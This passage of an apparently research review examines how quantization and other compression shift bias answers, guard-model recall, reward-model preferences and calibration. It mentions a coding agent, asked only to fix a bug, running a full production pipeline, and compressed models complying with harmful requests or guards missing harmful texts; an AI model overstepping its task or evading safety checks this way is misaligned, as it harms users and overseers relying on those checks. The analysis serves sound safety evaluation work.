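Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They quantized ten instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in five ways each, four at 4 bits and one at 8 bits. The ten originals and their 50 quantized versions then answered about 85,000 questions from 13 datasets on social bias. Nine datasets offer fixed options, and the option with the highest average probability per token counted as the model's answer. The other four call for free text, which Llama Guard 3 labelled safe or unsafe.

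Hua and colleagues measured the original model's uncertainty on the fixed-option datasets by entropy, scaled from 0 (one option has all the probability) to 1 (all options are equally likely). They called values above 0.66 high and those up to 0.33 low. The table covers six of the nine datasets, and a dash marks groups with almost no answers.

| Task (dataset) | Answers with high uncertainty | Changed, high | Changed, medium | Changed, low |
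|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions about people (BBQ) | 22% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Polarizing questions in role-play (BiasLens-Choices) | 29% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| Word associations (IAT) | 99% | 17% | 5% | – |
| Is this text stereotyping or toxic? (CEB-Recognition) | 82% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Is this comment toxic? (Jigsaw) | 78% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Does this person earn over $50,000? (Adult) | 92% | 6% | 0% | – |

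The pattern fits the link between narrow margins and flips, although the "high" group is broad. With two options, entropy exceeds 0.66 whenever the more likely one has less than about 83 percent of the probability. In a reward model, that corresponds to a score margin below 1.6, and a large share of pairs may have margins that small.

The entropy scale probably explains much of why BBQ looks like an exception, with many changes even at medium uncertainty. BBQ questions have three options, and the models gave almost no probability to "can't be determined". An even split between the other two has an entropy of only 0.63, which counts as medium uncertainty. The margin between the top two options would have classed it as a close call.

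Hua and colleagues changed a model's uncertainty directly to test whether it causes flips or only correlates with them. They selected 5,322 BBQ questions, used half to fine-tune copies of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and kept the other half for testing. One form of training taught the model to prefer "can't be determined" to the stereotyped answer, which made it more certain. Another moved the two answers' probabilities closer together. They then rounded each copy to 4 bits. The less certain a copy was before rounding, the more of its answers flipped.

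This is fairly good evidence of cause, but it comes from a single small model, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have changed more than uncertainty. If the result extends to reward models, training that widens the margins on a category of pairs should make rounding less likely to change those preferences.

The overall bias scores changed much less than the individual answers. Hua and colleagues tested whether quantization had changed each model's score on each dataset, or on one area within it such as age or religion. They found that 17.8 percent of the changes were significant before correcting for the number of tests, and 11.4 percent after. The significant effects centred on zero, with increases in bias about as common as decreases. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who needs only a total, such as the share of biased answers on a benchmark.

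Among the scores with no significant change, however, 13 to 14 percent of individual answers had still flipped between biased and unbiased on IAT and BBQ, and 21 percent had on FMT10K, a dataset of five-turn conversations. The FMT10K figure is less certain because it depends on Llama Guard's labels. Hua and colleagues checked the labels by hand on three other free-text datasets. When the label for a response changed between safe and unsafe, the annotator agreed with the change in 64 percent of cases overall, but in only 40 percent for one set of continuations. They did not check FMT10K, although they cite earlier work in which Llama Guard 3 performed about as well as GPT-4 at evaluating bias. The fixed-option results don't depend on such labels, so they are a better basis for estimates.

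Bias changed more for individual social groups than the totals did. For each group in BBQ, Hua and colleagues subtracted the share of answers that became unbiased from the share that became biased. The result was −14.1 points for short people in Qwen2.5-14B with GPTQ, and +18.6 points for men in Qwen2.5-0.5B with plain 4-bit rounding. Across all 50 quantized models, the results for the same two groups were only −1.1 and +1.6 points.

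The two extremes come from different models and are the largest of many comparisons, so repeating the tests would probably give less extreme values. The figure for short people covers only 64 questions. The figure for men covers 732, but in the same small model the figure for women rose by 17.0 points, which looks more like a general increase in bias than harm to one group. Qwen2.5-14B is a better example of bias changing in opposite directions for different groups. Across its five quantized versions combined, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points while those about men rose by 7. In the flip formula, μ was negative for short people, positive for men and close to zero on average.

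Rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2 percent of the bias scores, compared with 9 to 13 percent for the 4-bit methods. Hua and colleagues detected no effect of model size between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Dutta and colleagues, however, saw fewer flips in larger models. Under 4-bit GPTQ, the rate was 4.3 percent for Llama2-70b and 8.3 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Bias that appears as precision falls

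Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. They used 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, for which the correct answer is always that the text doesn't give enough information, and sampled five answers to each. They then took the questions on which the uncompressed model never gave a stereotyped answer and counted how many received at least one after compression.

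| Model | Newly stereotyped, 8-bit | Newly stereotyped, 4-bit | Newly stereotyped, 3-bit | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | Rise in perplexity, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

One stereotyped answer in five is a low threshold, so sampling noise may account for some of the 8-bit cases, but it can't explain the 3-bit results. At 3 bits, Phi-3.5-mini chose the stereotype 19.5 percent of the time, averaged over all the formerly unbiased questions. Only 21.1 percent of those questions had changed, so the model must have given the stereotyped answer to the changed questions in about nine samples out of ten.

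The counts in the table leave out questions on which the models became less biased. Where the uncompressed models had nearly always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit versions chose it in only 71 percent of samples. But far more questions had started out unbiased, so the changes didn't cancel out. The overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 to 24.2 percent, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 percent. Engineers checking perplexity would have seen little sign of a problem in Mistral-7B, but they would probably have noticed the 83 percent rise in Phi-3.5-mini.

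Perplexity can even improve while a model changes internally. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) tracks features, the recurring patterns that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's internal activations. Rounding a Gemma model to 7 bits slightly lowered its perplexity, yet nearly one feature in five degraded. The paper suggests mild regularization as a possible reason for the improvement but does not establish it. The result does not prove that behaviour changed, since a degraded feature need not alter any answer, but it is a reason to check behaviour directly.

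Results for larger models have been more reassuring. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B at eight levels of precision and Gemma-4-31B at six, along with a 1-bit model trained from the Qwen one. The models had to continue articles that open with a stereotype, and two uncompressed judge models labelled the results. At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 86 percent of its answers and Gemma in 63 percent. Those shares changed by −1.1 to +4.4 percentage points in every version that stored at least 4.0 bits per weight. A second set of prompts tested whether any of five answers endorsed the stereotype. Compressing Qwen to between 8 and 4 nominal bits changed that outcome in 9 to 13 percent of cases, about as often as repeated sampling alone would.

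Below 2.8 bits, the rebuttal rate fell by 25 to 54 points. Many of Qwen's answers at that level only repeated the opening of the article. The 1-bit model kept writing, and its endorsements rose from 8 to 28 percent of answers. The rebuttal rate of Gemma's most compressed version fell by 28 points according to one judge and 10 according to the other, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Gemma's accuracy on BBQ's multiple-choice questions stayed at 99 to 100 percent throughout, so that test alone would not have revealed the drop.

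Ferrara calculated bits per weight from the model files because the labels are misleading. Two versions labelled "3-bit" store 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight once the parts kept at higher precision are included. Rath and Maliakkal rounded weights in groups of 64, so their 3-bit weights take about 3.5 bits each if every group also has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so the two studies' 3-bit results don't conflict. Their 4-bit results do differ, and the likely reasons include model size, the type of task, and Ferrara's comparison with sampling noise.

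### Pruning, distillation and other languages

Quantization lowers scores less than the other two main kinds of compression on most tests, but safety scores don't follow the same pattern. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) applied seven compression techniques to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested the compressed models on more than 40 datasets. They expressed each score as a percentage of the uncompressed model's score. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

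| Compressed model | Knowledge | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPTQ at 4 bits | 99.9 | 84.4 | 77.5 |
| Llama, AWQ at 4 bits | 99.8 | 98.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama, half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 83.7 | 100.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama, distilled to half size (Minitron-Width) | 95.1 | 84.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen, AWQ at 4 bits | 99.0 | 93.1 | 102.6 |
| Qwen, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 91.9 | 71.9 | 124.1 |

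The first two rows have the same number of bits and almost the same knowledge score, but differ by nearly 14 points on safety. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. For fairness and privacy it was 0.36 and 0.33, neither significant. With only 17 combinations, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, so fairness or privacy could still have a moderate link with performance. The pruned Llama model's high safety score may be misleading, because a damaged model may be scored as safe simply for failing to give a useful answer to a harmful request.

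An English average can also hide losses in other languages. After 4-bit GPTQ, Llama kept practically all of its original accuracy on the English MMLU, but only 88 percent on a version covering 14 languages. With AWQ, it kept 97 percent on the multilingual version. Qwen lost little with either method. The depth-pruned and distilled Llama model kept 99 percent in English and 76 percent across the 14 languages.

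von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression harms multilingual ability disproportionately. Their own figures support this for distillation and for some quantized models, but less well for pruning. Wanda left Llama with 66 percent of its English accuracy and 73 percent of its multilingual accuracy, so English suffered more. They also looked for a greater loss in languages with little training data and found no consistent one. A compressed evaluator that scores text in several languages therefore needs a test in each, since neither the English result nor the amount of training data predicts the loss reliably.

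### From answering questions to scoring responses

How far these findings apply to an evaluator depends on how it produces its verdict. The flip results apply most directly to general chat models prompted to choose between responses A and B, because that task is much like answering a multiple-choice question. The decline in "unknown" answers suggests a further risk for judges that may declare a tie, since compression could make them do so less often. This risk does not apply to a reward model that outputs only a number.

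Two of Hua and colleagues' datasets, CEB-Recognition and Jigsaw, resemble the work of a guard model. The model answers yes or no to whether a text is stereotyping or toxic. Across the three uncertainty groups combined, quantization changed about 10 percent of the verdicts on CEB-Recognition and 8 percent on Jigsaw. These were general models not trained for the task, some of them very small, and about four in five answers were in the high-uncertainty group. A trained guard model would probably be more certain about most texts, so quantization would change fewer of its verdicts, except on borderline texts.

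The free-text results are the hardest to apply to reward models. When a model writes, one changed word alters everything that follows, and most of Hua and colleagues' quantized models departed from the original wording within the first quarter of the response. A scalar reward model reads a finished response once, so its errors can't build up this way, though they can in a judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The bias tests also differ from an evaluator's task, because a model that produces more stereotypes after compression may or may not give higher scores to stereotypes that another model has written.

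The rerankers used in search are closer in form to a scalar reward model, and scores for ranking quality can hide changes just as average accuracy can. If rounding swaps two equally relevant documents, a score based on relevance stays the same. In best-of-N selection, a compressed reward model could pick a different response of equal benchmark quality, and a policy trained on the selected responses would then learn from different text. Ties like those that Yang and colleagues found in low-precision rerankers can also change the order.

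Reward models differ most from the models in these studies in how they are trained. Most of the studied models learned to predict text and follow instructions, whereas training on preference pairs should widen many of a reward model's margins. The flip rates for chat models therefore can't be used to predict a reward model's flip rate.

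## Do compressed reward models, judges and guard models flip on safety cases?

Compressed guard models do flip on safety cases, at least slightly. Red Hat AI rounded the weights of Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 to 4 bits and tested it on 39 safety datasets. The average score hardly changed, but the compressed guard caught a smaller share of harmful texts on 28 of the datasets and a larger share on 8. An image guard lost 9 points of accuracy on one kind of image when its developers compressed its cache. No one appears to have published an equivalent test on a reward model, so the evidence for reward models comes from small models that developers trained separately.

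### The missing comparison

The most informative experiment would be to score the safety pairs in RewardBench with a reward model, quantize or prune that model, score the pairs again and count the reversed preferences in each subcategory. RewardBench sorts its 2,985 pairs into four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and the overall score is the mean of the four category scores, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) explains. A 4-point fall in the safety score alone would therefore lower the overall score by only 1 point. The newer *RewardBench 2* (2025) also has a separate safety score, alongside scores for factuality, instruction following, mathematics, focus and ties.

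No published study appears to report either benchmark by category for a quantized or pruned reward model. Nor does any appear to count the verdicts that a judge model changes after quantization. The available comparisons differ a good deal in how much they reveal about compression:

| Evaluator | Same trained weights in both versions? | Safety results broken down by | Evidence about compression |
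|---|---|---|---|
| Text guard, 12 billion parameters, quantized | Yes | 39 datasets | Good |
| Image guard, 8 billion parameters, cache quantized | Yes | 10 datasets | Good |
| Text guard for phones, pruned, quantized and distilled | No | 9 languages | Weak |
| Small reward models | No | One safety category | Very weak |
| Small judge models | No | No safety data | Very weak |

Comparing two versions of a model with the same trained weights isolates the effect of compression, because separately trained models also differ in what they learned. Even the comparisons that do this report only totals, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out.

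### Llama Guard 4 at three levels of precision

Llama Guard 4 is a pruned version of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, according to NVIDIA's technical documentation page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025). The reference evaluator in these tests is therefore already compressed, and the tests measure only the effect of rounding it afterwards.

Red Hat AI made the W4A16 and W8A8 versions with GPTQ, using groups of 128 weights and 1,024 calibration texts for W4A16, and 512 calibration texts for W8A8. Its FP8 version needed no calibration texts. All three keep the output layer at its original precision. The table summarises the results on the 39 datasets. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The counts, the tests and the averages in the last four rows are calculated from the published scores.

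| | Uncompressed | W4A16 | W8A8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.673 |
| Average recall | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Recall on DecodingTrust Stereotypes | 0.419 | 0.370 | 0.424 | 0.430 |
| Datasets where recall fell / rose / held | – | 28 / 8 / 3 | 22 / 10 / 7 | 11 / 19 / 9 |
| Sign test, two-sided p | – | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average size of the change in recall, either way (points) | – | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
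| Average change on six hate and stereotype datasets (points) | – | −2.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

If rounding were equally likely to raise or lower recall on each dataset, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 among the 36 datasets where recall changed would occur about once in 800 tries. The W8A8 guard tended in the same direction, but the result was only borderline significant. The FP8 guard tended slightly towards flagging more, which could easily be chance.

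The W4A16 guard also raised fewer false alarms. Red Hat AI gives only recall and F1, but the false alarms can be worked out from

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful texts caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of harmful texts missed. The dataset XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous. Recall there fell from 0.780 to 0.765, so the guard caught 153 unsafe prompts instead of 156. The F1 scores, 0.834 before and 0.832 after, imply 15 false alarms instead of 18. Both versions made 62 errors, so accuracy on XSTest didn't change at all, although at least six verdicts did.

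The same calculation shows clearly fewer false alarms on five other datasets and clearly more on one. The rounded guard thus labels fewer texts unsafe, whether or not they are harmful. This is the shift μ from the flip formula, with the margin measured as the preference for "unsafe" over "safe". F1 falls only a little on mixed datasets because the drop in false alarms offsets some of the extra misses.

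Recall fell more on hate speech and stereotypes, by an average of 2.6 points across six datasets, compared with 0.4 points across the other 33. It rose on one dataset of abusive messages to chatbots. The largest drop was on DecodingTrust Stereotypes, where the guard missed an extra 49 texts in every 1,000. DecodingTrust builds these statements from templates, so many of them are alike and the guard's verdicts on them may have flipped together. The grouping into hate speech and other harms was also chosen after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis to test on another model.

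The other two versions did slightly better than the original on DecodingTrust Stereotypes. So reducing a guard's precision does not always worsen its performance on this kind of text first, and the effect depends on how the weights are rounded. Masud and Shefa similarly found that two 4-bit methods shifted a model's preference for pandas in opposite directions. A good result for one compressed version of a guard is therefore weak evidence that another version will do well.

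The sign test makes the lean toward losses look more certain than it is. It counts every dataset equally, though at least four of the eight gains and three of the 28 losses are changes of a single prompt. Some datasets also overlap or come from the same project. If the 36 datasets were equivalent to only 18 independent ones, split 14 to 4, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would rise to 3 percent. With 12 datasets split 9 to 3, it would be 15 percent. Red Hat AI reports one set of results for each version, so we can't tell how much recall would vary if only the batch size or hardware changed. The lean at W4A16 is probably real, but a second run on different hardware could weaken the evidence for it.

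Calibration data might have contributed. The two versions that leaned towards "safe" both used calibration texts from a dataset for compressing language models in general, and the FP8 version used none. But the two versions that leaned towards "safe" also use integer formats, so we can't separate the possible causes from the three cards alone. It would take little compute to test the effect of calibration data by rounding the guard to W4A16 again with hateful and harmless conversations among the calibration texts.

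A shift towards "safe" verdicts adds to a weakness that guard models already had. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that most uncompressed guards miss a larger share of harmful texts than the share of harmless texts they wrongly flag. For example, Llama Guard 3 missed 50 percent of the harmful prompts in one collection of real user messages and flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones. On the 39 datasets here, Llama Guard 4 missed an average of 43 percent of harmful texts uncompressed and 44 percent at 4-bit precision, so the choice of guard matters far more overall than the choice of precision.

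### An image guard with a compressed cache

In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe an image guard with 8 billion parameters that labels a picture as safe or assigns it to a category of harm. They also tested it with a 4-bit key-value cache. The table covers seven of their ten datasets. The last column is the change in accuracy multiplied by the number of images.

| Dataset | Images | Accuracy, normal cache | Accuracy, 4-bit cache | Net change in correct answers |
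|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T (ten categories) | 2,454 | 92.0% | 91.3% | −17 |
| Cigarettes | 395 | 97.0% | 87.8% | −36 |
| Real-life violence | 11,073 | 88.6% | 83.1% | −609 |
| Self-harm by hanging | 544 | 82.2% | 77.7% | −24 |
| Gunmen | 1,310 | 72.6% | 68.7% | −51 |
| Sexual images | 22,400 | 95.1% | 92.5% | −582 |
| Weapons | 89 | 98.9% | 100% | +1 |

Accuracy fell on nine of the ten datasets. Xu and colleagues call the degradation slight, which is fair for VisionHarm-T, their main benchmark, but the error rate on the cigarette images rose from 3 to 12 percent. In return, the average time per image fell from 0.313 to 0.305 seconds.

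Overall accuracy on VisionHarm-T could easily hide a problem with a rare category. Safe images and images of weapons or drugs make up 82 percent of the test set, and only 15 images show self-harm. The uncompressed guard recognised 12 of those. If the compressed guard had missed all 12, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.5 points, less than the actual drop of 0.7 points.

The separate self-harm dataset contains only harmful images, so every error is either a miss or a wrong category. A wrong category is harmless in practice, because a guard that labels a picture of self-harm as violence still blocks it. The uncompressed guard classified 88 percent of these images as unsafe but put only 82 percent in the right category. Xu and colleagues don't report what share the guard classified as unsafe with the 4-bit cache, so the number of extra images that would get through is unknown.

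A 4-bit cache had a similar effect on Mistral-7B, which complied with harmful requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity barely rose. In both models, narrower measures changed a lot even though the broad one changed little. The image guard is the more direct evidence because it is built only to classify harm.

### Llama Guard on a phone, language by language

Fedorov and colleagues used an internal test set to compare their compressed guard model for phones with the ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 in nine languages. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guard flags.

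| Language | F1, ordinary | F1, compressed | False positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
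| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

Outside English, Fedorov and colleagues report that the compressed guard's F1 is higher in three languages, equal in one and lower in four, and its false positive rate is not better in any of them. These figures contradict their introduction, where they write that both measures are better in English and in five of the eight other languages. In their results section they claim only that F1 is on par or higher in five of the eight, which is true only if German counts as on par, at 0.847 against 0.851.

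The English results showed no harm from compression, but across the other eight languages, the average false positive rate rose from 8.1 to 10.9 percent and average F1 fell by 1 point. In French, the compressed guard model wrongly flagged 72 of every 1,000 harmless texts, up from 12 before compression.

The French figure may exaggerate the damage, though. The ordinary guard's false positive rate of 1.2 percent in French is far below its rate in any other language, and below the 3.6 percent of Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard. That low rate may be partly luck, which a second model would be unlikely to repeat. In the Italian row, two separately trained models agree to three decimal places on both measures, which is either a coincidence or a copying error.

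In Portuguese and Vietnamese, this guard's F1 rose even though false alarms became more common, which is possible only if it also caught more of the harmful texts. It therefore flagged more of both the harmful and the harmless texts in those languages, while the 4-bit (W4A16) version of Llama Guard 4 flagged fewer texts. So compression doesn't consistently make guards more lenient or more strict.

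It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from compression. Both guards start from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B, but Meta fine-tuned them separately. Only the compressed guard learned from a teacher model, and this distillation raised its F1 by 1.3 points. If that gain applies to English, where the compressed guard leads by 0.5 points, it would have trailed by about 0.8 points without the teacher. To isolate the effect of quantization, researchers would need to test the pruned and distilled guard in every language before and after quantizing it.

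Evidence from ordinary language models makes it plausible that rounding has some effect. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five models on inputs of at least 64,000 tokens and on tasks with long outputs. Rounding to 8 bits reduced accuracy by about 0.8 percent on average. The 4-bit methods reduced it much more, and the losses tended to be larger in languages other than English. Messages to a phone guard are far shorter, so the size of those losses doesn't apply to them.

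### Smaller reward models and judges

For reward models, the closest published comparison is between small models and large ones. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) trained reward models with 150 and 400 million parameters and tested them on RewardBench, with the two chat categories merged into one. The "specialists" are three separate models, one for each category.

| Reward model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
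|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Pan's specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| Pan's single model for all categories | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Pan's smaller specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |

The larger specialists score 10.9 points lower than the 70-billion-parameter model in chat and 3.5 points lower in safety, but slightly higher in reasoning. Their overall score is 4.6 points lower, a gap that doesn't represent any of the three categories well. In this respect, the results agree with those for compressed models.

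But we can't learn much about compression from the comparison. Pan's models started from a different kind of language model and learned from different data. They also take both responses as input and choose between them, whereas the official RewardBench procedure has a reward model score each response separately. Pan acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. Among the models with 400 million parameters, safety accuracy ranges from 73 to 89 percent, so training alone can change it by more than the gap between the best small model and the large one.

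Larger models vary as well. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models from many language models and found gains of up to about 14 percent over similarly sized versions of the usual choice, Llama 3. *RewardBench 2* found differences even among reward models built from successive training stages of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. So a team that replaces a large reward model with a small one from another family can't attribute a change in safety scores to size.

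Distillation has a similar complication because it retrains the model. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) distilled several generative reward models into one, which had the same base model as its teachers and so was no smaller. Before introducing their method, they show how a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy changes as ordinary reinforcement learning covers more subjects. Adding mathematics raised its accuracy on mathematical comparisons from 86.6 to 96.4 percent but lowered its safety accuracy from 71.9 to 68.9 percent. Adding code lowered safety accuracy further, to 68.0 percent, and it rose only when safety data was added, reaching 82.2 percent.

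The same could happen in the fine-tuning that usually follows pruning. Su and colleagues' figures suggest that fine-tuning mostly on mathematics and code could alone lower safety accuracy by a few points. An experiment on a pruned evaluator would need the unpruned evaluator, fine-tuned on the same data, as a control.

Teams that want a cheaper judge often choose a smaller model from the same family. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this with Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Going from the largest to the smallest lowered accuracy by 21.5 points on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead a judge, and by 6.3 points on human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, a set of everyday comparisons, the smallest judge scored 1 point higher than the largest. It also scored 6.5 points higher on a set of technical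 answers, though with only 200 examples that could be chance.

On LLMBar the smallest judge was right only 46.3 percent of the time, slightly below chance. Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts raised this only to 48.2 percent, because the judge made nearly the same errors each time. Most of the loss in accuracy came at the smallest sizes. Between neighbouring sizes, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

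None of the four datasets is about safety, and a smaller model from the same family is not a compressed copy of the larger one. The result is relevant to safety mainly because of LLMBar. A response that sounds helpful but contains a dangerous error is more like LLMBar's misleading answers than like the answers in an everyday comparison, so a team that tested a small judge only on everyday comparisons could miss the loss.

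Yang and colleagues also swapped the order in which the judge sees the two responses. The smallest judge changed its verdict on 32 percent of the LLMBar pairs, and the MiniMax judges, which were more accurate, on 12 to 15 percent. A test comparing a quantized judge with the original would therefore need to show both judges the responses in the same order, or average over both orders, because the effect of order could otherwise hide the effect of quantization.

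### Compression of a different kind

Two papers report that "compression" in reward models affects safety, but neither studies smaller or lower-precision models. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla studied information-bottleneck training, which narrows a reward model's internal representation. They used sparse autoencoders to list the features present before and after the bottleneck. The bottleneck removed all the spurious features they tracked, but it also weakened features relevant to safety. Even with the best setting, the model's average score on RewardBench was lower than an ordinary reward model's.

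*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) uses "compression" to mean that a model's internal states become more alike. Fine-tuning a Llama-based reward model on a narrow preference reduced the angle between its representations of harmful and sound responses from 27.6 to 3.5 degrees, measured at the token that determines the score. This happened whether the fine-tuning taught a preference for harm or only for politeness, and the spread of the raw scores also narrowed sharply.

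That second effect could make later quantization riskier, because two internal states that point in nearly the same direction tend to give a narrow margin. But rounding may also disturb similar states in similar ways, so that more of the error cancels out. Researchers could test which effect is larger by quantizing such a reward model before and after the narrow fine-tuning and counting the flips on the same safety pairs.

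## Does compression change an evaluator's confidence and the right threshold?

Compression can change both an evaluator's confidence and the right threshold, and a test that only compares pairs of responses can miss these changes. For example, a guard model blocks a text when its probability of "unsafe" crosses a threshold. If quantization lowers that probability for every text but keeps the texts in the same order, the guard can block fewer of them. Most measurements of confidence before and after quantization come from general language models, where the match between confidence and accuracy gets worse somewhat more often than it improves. There is less evidence on guard models. In one small test, one 4-bit format changed the label of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, from "Unsafe" to "Controversial".

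### Why the right order is not enough

If a shift changes the scores of two responses equally, a reward model still prefers the same one. A guard compares a single score with a fixed threshold, so a shift can change its decision.

Some uses of an evaluator, such as finding the 50 worst recordings of AI coding agents, need only a correct ranking. But if every score above 8 out of 10 triggers a review, the scores have to be accurate. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models graded such recordings for severity from 1 to 10, and their scores varied widely. When an agent that was asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, one judge scored the failure 2 and others scored it 7, against a reference score of 8.

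A guard can also rank texts well but have a badly placed threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested uncompressed guards on responses from the SafeRLHF dataset. The smallest ShieldGemma model scored 91 out of 100 on a measure of ranking, but its F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5 was 26.

### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Of the texts that a guard rates 70 percent likely to be unsafe, about 70 percent should be unsafe. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts predictions into groups with similar probabilities, takes the gap in each group between the average probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps:

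ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |frequency_b − probability_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard rates 100 texts, of which 42 are unsafe, and compression lowers its log-odds of "unsafe", log(p / (1 − p)), by 1 for every text.

| Texts | Actually unsafe | Probability before | Probability after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 (10%) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
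| 20 | 8 (40%) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 18 (90%) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

ECE rises from 0 to about 14 percent (0.4 × 0.06 + 0.2 × (0.20 + 0.24 + 0.13)). At a threshold of 0.5, the original guard flags the last two groups and catches 30 of the 42 unsafe texts, while the compressed guard flags only the last group and catches 18. Accuracy falls only from 78 to 74 percent because the compressed guard also raises 8 fewer false alarms. Compression does not change how the texts rank by score, so lowering the threshold to 0.27 restores every original decision.

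Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce ECE, would not restore them. It divides the log-odds by a positive constant fitted on labelled examples. This never changes their sign, so a text that fell below 0.5 stays below 0.5. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, fitted a temperature to each of six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, which reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any labels.

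A guard with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still be unreliable. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, at 12.7 percent, yet it missed 54 percent of harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless texts. Its ECE was 3 percent on harmful texts and 73 percent on harmless ones, because a model that flags nearly everything will look well calibrated on harmful texts. A comparison before and after compression therefore needs separate ECEs for harmful and harmless texts.

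### Calibration at full precision

Many guard models were poorly calibrated before compression. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* evaluated nine guards in 2024, and even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4 percent on prompts and 11.4 percent on responses. Several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90 percent.

On jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 percent and an ECE of 34.9 percent. Overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE that high, because it can't add more than the error rate, which is at most 13 percent at that F1. If both figures are right, WildGuard was often correct with only moderate confidence. Those verdicts would be close to the threshold, where a small shift from compression could reverse them.

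Later results are mixed. Hu's four dedicated guards had an average ECE of 13 percent on benchmarks with no documented overlap with their training data. Lek and colleagues report 13.8 percent for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 percent for their own guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3 percent for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5 percent after temperature scaling. The test sets differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the guards.

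The same paper describes a guard that reasons before giving its verdict, with 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one. With the threshold set to flag at most 1 percent of harmless texts, this guard kept about a tenth of its recall. If compression shifted such a guard's verdicts, engineers could do little to correct them by moving the threshold.

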